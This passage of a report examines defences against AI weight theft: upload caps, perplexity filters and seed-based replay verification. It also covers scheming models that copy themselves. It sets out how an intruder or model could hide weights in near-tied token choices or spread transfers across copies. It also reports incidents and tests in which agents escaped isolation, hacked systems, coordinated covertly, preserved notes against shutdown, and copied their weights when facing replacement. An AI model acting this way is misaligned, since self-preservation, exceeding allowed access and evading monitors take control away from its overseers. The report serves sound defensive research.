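A cap covers only the connection it is installed on. Storage devices that hold several terabytes fit in a pocket, so someone with physical access can avoid the network. Greenblatt proposed a data centre with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves and a rule that staff work in groups. The SL5 draft requires rooms built to the standard that the US government uses for secret information. The draft also creates a physical route around the limit, because it has devices carry data between enclaves.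 The safety of those devices depends on their encryption and on the people who handle them.

Many AI companies run their models in data centers they do not control. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are no more secure than the cloud providers that host them. An upload limit on Anthropic's own systems may not stop a cloud provider's employee with direct access to the machines.

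A data centre sends out logs, backups and test results as well as customers' answers, and engineers connect to it for maintenance. These paths can be just as important, so each needs to pass through the same cap or have its own. Employees who download large amounts of model output for analysis may need almost as much capacity as customers do. If a developer exempts such traffic, the cap no longer sets a minimum time for stealing the weights.

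Small secrets such as Ding's files get through any cap that leaves room for useful work, and so do some weights. A company that adapts a public model may have only an adapter to protect, which Rinberg says is typically 10 to 200 MB. If a small office sends out 1 GB a day, a cap at that level would delay the theft of a 100 MB adapter by less than two and a half hours. Even with the best lossless compression in the study, the delay would be only about a day.

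A cap also does little against model extraction, because the connection is meant to carry the answers that an extractor collects. For the same reason, a cap can slow down a thief who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, but it cannot reveal the theft.

Finally, an intruder who controls the servers may not need to steal the weights, because they can use the model where it is, without the safeguards and monitoring that apply to customers. Greenblatt considers this much less harmful than a full theft, though still a serious problem. The developer can end the misuse by removing the intruder, which would not be possible with a stolen copy. Until then, an upload limit will not reveal the misuse, because the intruder can use a very capable model while sending out only a few pages of text.

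## Checking that outputs are what the model would have produced

Neither an upload limit nor a rate-based detector can reveal steganography in a model's answers. An intruder who controls the servers that generate the answers can hide pieces of the weights in the choice of words without changing the number or length of the answers.

The intruder has this choice because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it then draws one at random. After "the cat sat", both "on" and "beside" are reasonable. If the intruder makes such choices deliberately and a partner outside knows how to read them, ordinary-looking answers can carry stolen data.

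### Filters for improbable text

A thief who sent the weights as arbitrary tokens would produce gibberish. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen proposed running a small language model over all outgoing text and flagging whatever it finds too improbable. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log Q(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

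where $Q$ is the probability that the small model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the small model was, on average, as unsure as if it had to pick from ten equally likely tokens.

The filter can work on copies of the answers, so it does not delay them, and the developer can tolerate many false alarms. Karvonen calculated that even if 100 MB of flagged text got out every day, a thief would need 20,000 days to move 2 TB.

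But a thief can hide data in text that the filter doesn't flag. One reader of the post objected that fluent text is still partly unpredictable, and someone who controls the choice of tokens can use that unpredictability to carry data. The reader preferred compression because a cap on the compressed size is a hard limit and easier to enforce. Karvonen replied that the filter still reduces how much a thief can hide in each token, and that a developer can use both the filter and compression.

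*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) cites a 2002 theorem that limits all such filters. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that, for any efficient test of the text alone, an adversary can hide data in text that triggers the test hardly more often than honest text does. The proof assumes only that basic cryptography works. The hidden data can take up nearly all of the text's unpredictability, so a developer who wants a tighter limit on it must make honest text more predictable to the monitor.

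### Replaying answers with the same random numbers

Rinberg's team found a way to check that outputs are what the model would have produced. The software that draws the tokens computes its "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who knows the seed can recompute them. In the proposed system, the developer logs every prompt and answer along with its seed and the model version. A separate verification server re-runs a random sample of the logged requests on a trusted copy of the model, and security staff investigate large discrepancies.

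Many servers draw tokens with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each token $i$ a raw score $\ell_i$, and the seed supplies a random number $g_i$ for it. The server then picks the token with the highest total:

$$y^* = \arg\max_i\left(\frac{\ell_i}{T} + g_i\right)$$

The temperature $T$ sets how much the random numbers matter. Suppose $T$ is 1, "on" has a score of 5.0, and "beside" has a score of 4.2. If the seed adds 0.3 to "on" and 1.6 to "beside", the totals are 5.3 and 5.8, so an honest server must write "beside", and something went wrong if the log shows "on".

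The verification server reads the logged prompt and answer together, computes the scores at every position in one pass, and checks each token given the logged text before it. If it generated its own answer instead, the two texts would diverge after one different token and the comparison would become useless. Checking the logged text is typically three to ten times faster than generating it.

### Why honest servers do not always match

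Honest tokens don't always match, because the two servers can compute slightly different scores. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, which varies with the type of chip and with how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest, but they can if the two best scores are as close as 5.800 and 5.799.

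Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched when both servers used the same seed. Where they differed, the token was usually one of only two or three candidates. Rinberg's team also sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the answers, all those that had been identical so far continued the same way. The figure was 99.8% for a Llama model on the team's own machines, so much of the variation probably comes from the conditions in a busy data centre.

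The verification server therefore has to judge whether rounding could explain a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues describe a simple score for this:

$$\log \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the winning total and the logged token's total, $\sigma$ is the typical size of the rounding noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A logged token that matches the winner has a gap of zero and scores −0.69. A token with a gap of twice the typical noise scores −3.8, and larger gaps quickly become implausible. An intruder who wants to avoid implausible tokens can hide data only where two or more candidates are nearly tied.

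### How much can still leak

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game. An intruder receives a random string of bits, which stands for the weights, and writes an answer meant to convey it to a partner outside. A warden who knows the seed can flag the answer, and then the intruder loses. Otherwise, the partner reads the answer and tries to reconstruct the string. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and leaves the partner with almost no better chance than guessing.

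Their main bound applies to any method of hiding data. If the warden would accept $N$ different answers, an accepted answer can tell the partner only which of the $N$ it is, and that amounts to $\log_2 N$ bits. Let $A_t(\tau)$ be the set of tokens at position $t$ that score at least the threshold $\tau$. An answer made up of such tokens can then carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t(\tau)|$$

bits. In an answer of 500 tokens, if 490 positions allow a single token and ten allow two, the limit is 10 bits. If the intruder could send any token at all, each would carry about 16 bits and the answer 8,000.

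This limit holds even if the partner knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. The related theorem also gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate, but for any useful threshold that limit is above 100%, so the developer has to measure the rate.

Two further bounds assume that the partner does not know the seed and that the seed is too long to smuggle out in the answer. Both also assume that about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. One bound limits the leak to little more than 0.02 bits per token, provided that each random number depends on the text so far and the server has little time to search for convenient answers. The other should be even tighter, because the server has to commit to each token before a trusted machine reveals the next random number. But its printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token for the same 2%, so the formula probably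 contains a mistake.

All three bounds rely on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The verification server runs honest code and is not itself a way out for the weights.
- The log records every message correctly, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The intruder cannot predict which answers the developer will check.
- The intruder cannot influence the random numbers. Otherwise the choice of seed could itself carry data, and every token would still match.
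- No other route is open, such as the timing of replies or messages that answer no request.

A developer should therefore not let customers choose seeds, although the paper's own threat model allows it in one place.

### From one day to 200

The team tested the method on two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It counted the tokens the warden would have accepted at each position and computed the most any thief could have hidden. It did not simulate thefts.

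The scores were imperfect because about 0.1% of honest tokens from one Qwen model received the worst possible value. The team therefore added a second test, based on how highly the model rated a token before the random numbers were applied. A token with a bad score counts as "suspicious" if the model rated it highly and as "dangerous" if not.

For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the usable capacity fell below 0.5% of the maximum, which slows a theft by a factor of at least 200. The paper applies this to the earlier example of a 1 TB model that a thief could otherwise take in about one day. It gives the daily text output as "1000Gb", which must mean gigabytes, because at 1000 gigabits a day the theft would take eight days even without the check. With 0.5% of the capacity, the thief can move 5 GB a day and needs 200 days.

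The false-positive rate is also inconsistent. The abstract gives it as below $10^{-2}$ (1%), but the list of contributions gives $10^{-2}$%, a hundred times lower. With 500-token answers, the higher rate would mean five false flags per answer, and the lower rate would mean one in every twenty answers. The lower figure is probably right, since the paper's graphs show the rate in percent. The rate counts only honest tokens flagged as dangerous, and up to 0.5% of tokens may also be classed as suspicious.

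The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can send any token, including gibberish that a perplexity filter would catch. In the compression tests described earlier, chatbot text shrank to about 1.5 bits per token, and a thief cannot hide more data in fluent text than the text's unpredictability allows. Replay leaves at most 0.08 bits per token, so it slows a thief who already has to write fluently by a factor of very roughly 20.

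Even so, 200 days is longer than the 122 days victims typically take to discover espionage. This delay probably does not multiply with the delay from compressing answers, because lossless compression preserves anything hidden in the tokens.

*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) found that the slowdown drops to between 60 and 118 times if the attacker also controls the prompts. Kezins recommends adjusting the mismatch tolerance to how unpredictable the text is at each point, instead of setting it once using ordinary traffic.

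### How many answers to check

A developer can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. The required sample size depends on the share of altered answers, not on total traffic, so a large provider can check a tiny part of its output. If a patient adversary alters one answer in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the sample has to be about ten times larger.

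The developer may sample an altered answer without recognising it. If the thief uses only near-ties, each answer looks much like an honest one with some rounding noise, so the developer has to combine evidence from many answers. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the developer to decide how.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. This is expected with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, because 250 answers contain more than 50,000 tokens.

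They propose a running total like the one Khilar used to add up weekly scores. For each answer, the monitor notes whether it contains a mismatch that rounding can hardly explain, because the expected token should have won by a clear margin. The total after $J$ answers is

$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J}\left(1+\lambda_j (A_j - q)\right)$$

where $A_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, and $q$ is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. The monitor sets $\lambda_j$ from earlier answers, and it stays at zero unless mismatches have been more frequent than $q$.

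Suppose $q$ is 10% and $\lambda_j$ is 5. An answer with a clear mismatch then multiplies the total by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If 10% of honest answers contain a clear mismatch, these factors average 1, so honest traffic does not raise the total on average. The monitor keeps seven such totals for different margins and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. As with Khilar's total, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, as long as the traffic still resembles the honest answers used to set $q$.

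Ortega-Fernandez's team simulated intruders with and without access to the seed. Those with access can tell where the near-ties are and confine their changes to them. The team tested these intruders at three levels of caution, and the last column shows the least cautious one:

| Model | Honest answers with any mismatch | Thefts caught, intruder without the seed | Thefts caught, least cautious intruder with the seed |
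|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 100% | 0% |

Intruders who lacked the seed typically set off the alarm within 6 to 14 answers, and the monitor never raised a false alarm. The most cautious intruders escaped almost every time on all four models when they had the seed. These results make a strong case for storing the seed and sampling tokens on a separate machine that someone who takes over the main server can't reach.

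The last two models in the table have more honest mismatches at wide margins, which makes an intruder's mismatches harder to distinguish. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and a small rounding difference may change which parts they use. Four models are too few to show that this is the cause.

The streams were short, and the team drew all of them from the same 250 test answers. A large provider produces that many answers almost immediately and could watch for far longer. Watching longer helps only if the theft pushes clear mismatches above the estimate $q$, which the team had to set high because it had only 125 honest answers to base it on. A provider with more trusted data could set it lower. The undetected thefts carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token, which Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider slow for stealing model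 weights but enough to leak small secrets.

### A known process instead of a learned baseline

Replay is less exposed to calibration poisoning than rate-based detectors, because it compares each answer with what the model should have written for that prompt and seed. The expected answer stays the same even if a thief starts with a few altered answers and slowly adds more, or if legitimate traffic grows.

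The developer still has to learn how much rounding noise to tolerate. Ortega-Fernandez's team assumes a trusted period in which the server is known to be clean. If an intruder was already altering answers during that period, the alterations become part of the tolerated noise, and the guarantee covers only later changes. The developer can reduce this risk by measuring the noise on machines that the intruder is unlikely to have reached and that have the same hardware and software. The developer has to repeat the measurement whenever the chips or software change.

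Replay also works on old requests, and *DiFR*, presented at ICML in 2026, makes it possible to verify any that were logged. After an alarm, a developer could therefore search months of old answers for the start of a slow theft, if the prompts, answers and seeds are still in the log.

The same check also finds ordinary faults, so companies have a reason to adopt it even if they consider this kind of theft unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether a provider had replaced a model with a cheaper version that stores its weights at lower precision.

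Small deviations were harder to detect when the team accepted several types of chip as legitimate. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check then could not distinguish a slight change in temperature from rounding noise, but it could when both servers used the same hardware and software. Neither *DiFR* nor the exfiltration study tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. Rinberg and colleagues warn that some versions could leave more room for hidden data.

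### Removing the noise

If honest servers always produced identical results, only one token would be acceptable at each position and the main bound would fall to zero. Several projects in 2026 came closer to identical results. *EigenAI* (2026) reports no differences in 10,000 runs on one type of chip, but small deviations between two types. The method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gave identical results on three generations of chips, though only for the linear layers, which are one part of the computation.

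*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the straightforward way to make outputs exactly repeatable is to stop grouping requests from different customers, which severely reduces how many requests a server can handle. The paper's own system generates text in the usual way, re-checks it in a fixed order before releasing it, and goes back if the results differ. Even with exact repetition, the verification server would still be needed to compare the outputs.

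Cryptographic proofs could show that a server did the right computation without requiring a second, trusted server. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still describes such proofs as infeasible for large models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving the computation in only a sample of a model's layers, and covers models with up to 70 billion parameters. Both of its authors work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the method.

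### What replay does not cover

An intruder who has taken over the main servers may be able to reach the verification server too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having separate teams run several verification servers, or using a version of the code from before the intrusion. Because the verification server does not have to answer customers, the developer can keep it almost entirely disconnected and let out little more than its verdicts.

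The check also detects a theft without stopping it. A developer could hold back each answer until it passes and regenerate any that fail, but it would have to check every answer and make customers wait. Otherwise, staff would have to rule out a software fault, which can look the same as theft, and then isolate the machines that produce suspicious text.

Replay gives no protection against model extraction, since the extractor wants the same answers that an honest server gives. It also fails if the model itself has been trained to reveal its weights or other secrets through messages hidden in its outputs. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes five open-weight models that researchers trained to take short secrets from their prompts and hide them in natural-looking text. A trusted copy of such a model would hide the same secret in the same words, so every token would match.

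## What changes when the adversary is the model itself

Researchers call a model scheming if it secretly pursues aims that its developers do not share. Such a model might attempt self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control. Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) covers this danger, as do the company's later reports on newer models.

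### How a model differs from a human intruder

A language model runs on the machines that hold its weights, but it has no ordinary way to read them out. It takes in text and produces text. To copy its weights, it needs a tool that can open the weight files, and developers can keep its tools on separate machines. A model that broke out of those machines would face the same upload limits as any other intruder.

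This also narrows the gap in output checking. A model would have to read its weights before it could hide them in its answers, so the weights would pass through its input, which the developer can log. Passwords and training methods are harder to protect, because the model may come across them in its normal work.

A model can hide an attack within its normal work. Before OpenAI releases a model, employees use it for real tasks outside its sandbox (the closed environment that restricts what it can reach). At that stage the model has access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Because the model is expected to be busy, heavy activity alone is not suspicious.

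A model that can read a company's internal messages and code may also learn how the company monitors it, including the false-alarm interval, which an outside customer has to guess. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. A scheming model might then help build or run the monitor meant to catch it.

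The model could also act through many copies of itself. OpenAI had 10,000 agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Copies could divide a transfer so that each sends very little, just as extractors spread their queries across many accounts. Since the copies share the same weights, they might arrive at the same plan without exchanging messages, so a monitor would have no communication to detect. A cap on the total data leaving the machines would still apply to everything they sent combined.

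Finally, a model may not give up out of fatigue or fear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that long-running models have more chances to take unwanted actions because they are persistent. OpenAI paused internal access to one such model after it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

### What works against a patient model

A model carrying out a slow theft has to keep track of what it has already taken. Many models start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so a plan that lasts for months needs notes that later sessions can find. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists constraints on the spread of complex plans among the factors that reduce risk.

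Agents can get around this if they find somewhere to write. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how OpenAI's agents left notes on a German wiki in 2026, some of them about preserving information in case individual agents were shut down. When the administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page with a name that would sort near the end. But the notes were public, so anyone who found them could read the agents' plans. Defenders can search for such notes regardless of how fast data moves.

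The developer can also record everything a model reads and writes, which no employer can do with a human insider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that such records are useful but that a search can easily miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. That search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

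The fourth incident therefore sat in Anthropic's logs for about seven months. The larger search is more reassuring, although it depended on one Claude model judging the work of others. If the reviewer had the same aims as a scheming model, it might let that model's work pass.

Logs of a model's reasoning are especially valuable if the model writes down what it intends to do. However, research, including some by Anthropic, has found that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual motives or goals (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

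A model stealing its own weights may also be replaced before it finishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and by 11 November Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) was reviewing its successor. The replay check described earlier would stretch the theft of a 1 TB model to 200 days, almost three times that interval. However, a developer may keep an old model running for customers after its successor appears. A model that expected to be replaced soon would have to copy its weights faster, which would make it easier to detect.

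### What models are able to do

Evidence that models can copy themselves has become much stronger since 2025. That March, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that nine AI systems had copied themselves. They already had access to the machine they copied themselves to, so they did not have to break in. The same year, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models could take weights out of systems with simple security but struggled to set up copies that would last.

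*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, May 2026) extended tests of self-replication to include hacking. Three open-weight models each broke into a vulnerable server, copied over their weights and the software needed to run them, and started a working copy. Some copies then did the same to another server. The smallest of the three models, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Among older models, Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% and GPT-5 in none.

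The researchers in both studies told the models to copy themselves, and the 2026 study used servers with known weaknesses. A 27-billion-parameter model is also far smaller than the multi-terabyte models that companies most want to protect. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that a model could move terabytes out of a guarded data centre, and weaker still that it could do so slowly enough to avoid an alarm. But models are getting better at breaking into systems, which a model would need to do to reach its own weights. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

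### What models are inclined to do

A model that copies itself on request may have no tendency to do so unasked. To keep control of the experiment, the 2025 replication study assigned the task. Tests for that tendency instead give a model a different task and an opportunity to copy itself.

In one such test from December 2024, the evaluation company Apollo Research told models to achieve a goal at all costs. The models then found files that revealed their developers' plan to replace them with a model that had a different goal, and a way to copy weights to another server. Some models copied what they took to be their own weights. In 2025 Anthropic saw Claude Opus 4 occasionally do the same in invented scenarios, generally when it was about to be retrained for clearly harmful purposes.

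No real weights moved in these tests. The researchers supplied a motive and an easy opportunity, and a model in Apollo's test needed only a simple command to make the copy. This is some evidence that models can choose self-exfiltration under pressure, but it doesn't show whether they would work at it patiently for months. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and then behave better than usual or play along with the story. Deliberately rare misbehaviour would be even harder to measure, because researchers might need a very large number of runs to observe it once.

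Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's current models. It also considers strong covert abilities unlikely, but acknowledges that it may have underestimated them. If such a model did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent a catastrophe. In the September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during security tests had made it less certain.

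Outsiders have had little chance to check these judgements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest known incident began inside OpenAI in July, during a test of models' hacking ability. The models, mainly an unreleased research model, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an internal service as a message board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

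That comes to roughly 60 per agent, so per-agent counts would have looked far less alarming than the total. The service the agents were using became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. More patient agents might not have overloaded the service.

The second OpenAI incident was smaller. On 20 September, an agent in training was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the DNS filtering and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. DNS is the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone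 stopped it by hand.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company's safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected this but did not stop it. OpenAI also decided to start a new run rather than resume training that model, so any plan that depended on the model's survival would have failed.

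A few questions to a chatbot contain very little data, so an alarm based on outgoing volume would probably not have gone off. The slow response also shows why a hard cap is useful even alongside a good monitor. In the earlier example of a 1 TB model behind a cap of 1 TB a day, a thief using the whole connection could take more than a tenth of the weights in two and three quarter hours. If the cap were low enough that the full theft took ten days, the thief would get about 1% in the same time.

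Anthropic's models have also gone beyond their instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed four milder kinds of behaviour, such as getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee, but copying weights was not among them.

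None of these incidents involved a model slowly exfiltrating its own weights. In most of them, the models seem to have been trying to complete tasks people had given them, using methods nobody had approved. The incidents are strong evidence that models can get past isolation and work together, but not that any model has a hidden long-term aim. As with extraction campaigns, the lack of a known slow case is only mildly reassuring.

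### Which of OpenAI's measures depend on noticing something

After the July and September incidents, OpenAI rebuilt the environment in which it trains its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the approach. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

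| Measure | Does someone or something have to notice a problem first? |
|---|---|
| Training without live internet access, using a stored copy of the web | No |
| Sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers around each other | No |
| Continual attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out | No, but the testers have to find the flaws |
| Monitoring of all use of frontier models | Yes |
| Automatic stop if a model reaches the internet | Yes |
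| Halt of a model's output within 35 seconds | Yes, because the time runs from the decision to intervene |
| Halt of output if the control system itself fails | No |

Isolation works against a slow model as well as a fast one if it has no gaps. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) explains that OpenAI's isolation is incomplete because the data centres keep some connections that the company needs to run and monitor its experiments.

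OpenAI had its own agents test the barriers for gaps. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said the tests had found no simple route to the internet that monitoring would miss. This assurance still depends partly on detection, and OpenAI accepts that future models may discover flaws nobody knows about. The testing agents might also leave some flaws unreported if they were scheming.

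OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the 35-second limit. The system stops output on the machines that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch. In September, it could have cut most of the two and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown. But it does not shorten the time before anyone becomes suspicious, when a patient adversary gains most. Under the August 2026 rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they must pause the activity.

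OpenAI's monitoring uses classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, rather than rate-based detectors. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. A model cannot escape this monitoring simply by acting less often, though it might choose actions that each have an innocent explanation. The August version of the system used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

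The offline environment protects training but not the later stage, when employees use the model for their work. At that stage OpenAI relies more on classifiers, monitoring and the model's alignment, and it specifically watches for data leaving the company. A scheming model that behaved well throughout training would therefore have more access and face fewer barriers, and the main defences would depend on noticing what it does.

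### Whether defences should wait for evidence

Some people regard the scheming model as speculation. TechRadar argues that the models in these incidents were doing what their designers had built them to do and had not gone "rogue", since their training pushed them to solve a benchmark and they cheated to solve it. On this view, better instructions and rewards would remove much of the problem, and elaborate defences against a model that secretly schemes would address something nobody has observed.

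Transformer, a publication about AI, calls the July attack a textbook case of loss of control, because the models carried it out even though OpenAI did not want it. That can be true even if the models had no hidden aim. A model that breaks out only to finish a task still does real damage, and the barriers that stop it would also hinder a model with a hidden aim.

Those who want defences in place beforehand point out that testing may not give enough warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic began using the model internally. The institute recommends releasing models in stages and monitoring them throughout. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying that companies should have to document the safety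 of a frontier training run before they continue it.

The case for acting early against weight exfiltration is strong because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy. Upload limits and isolation are also justified as protection against human thieves, who certainly exist. Measures aimed mainly at scheming models, such as pausing training or examining every model's reasoning, are harder to justify by the evidence of scheming alone, but the incidents of 2026 already gave OpenAI enough reason to adopt them.
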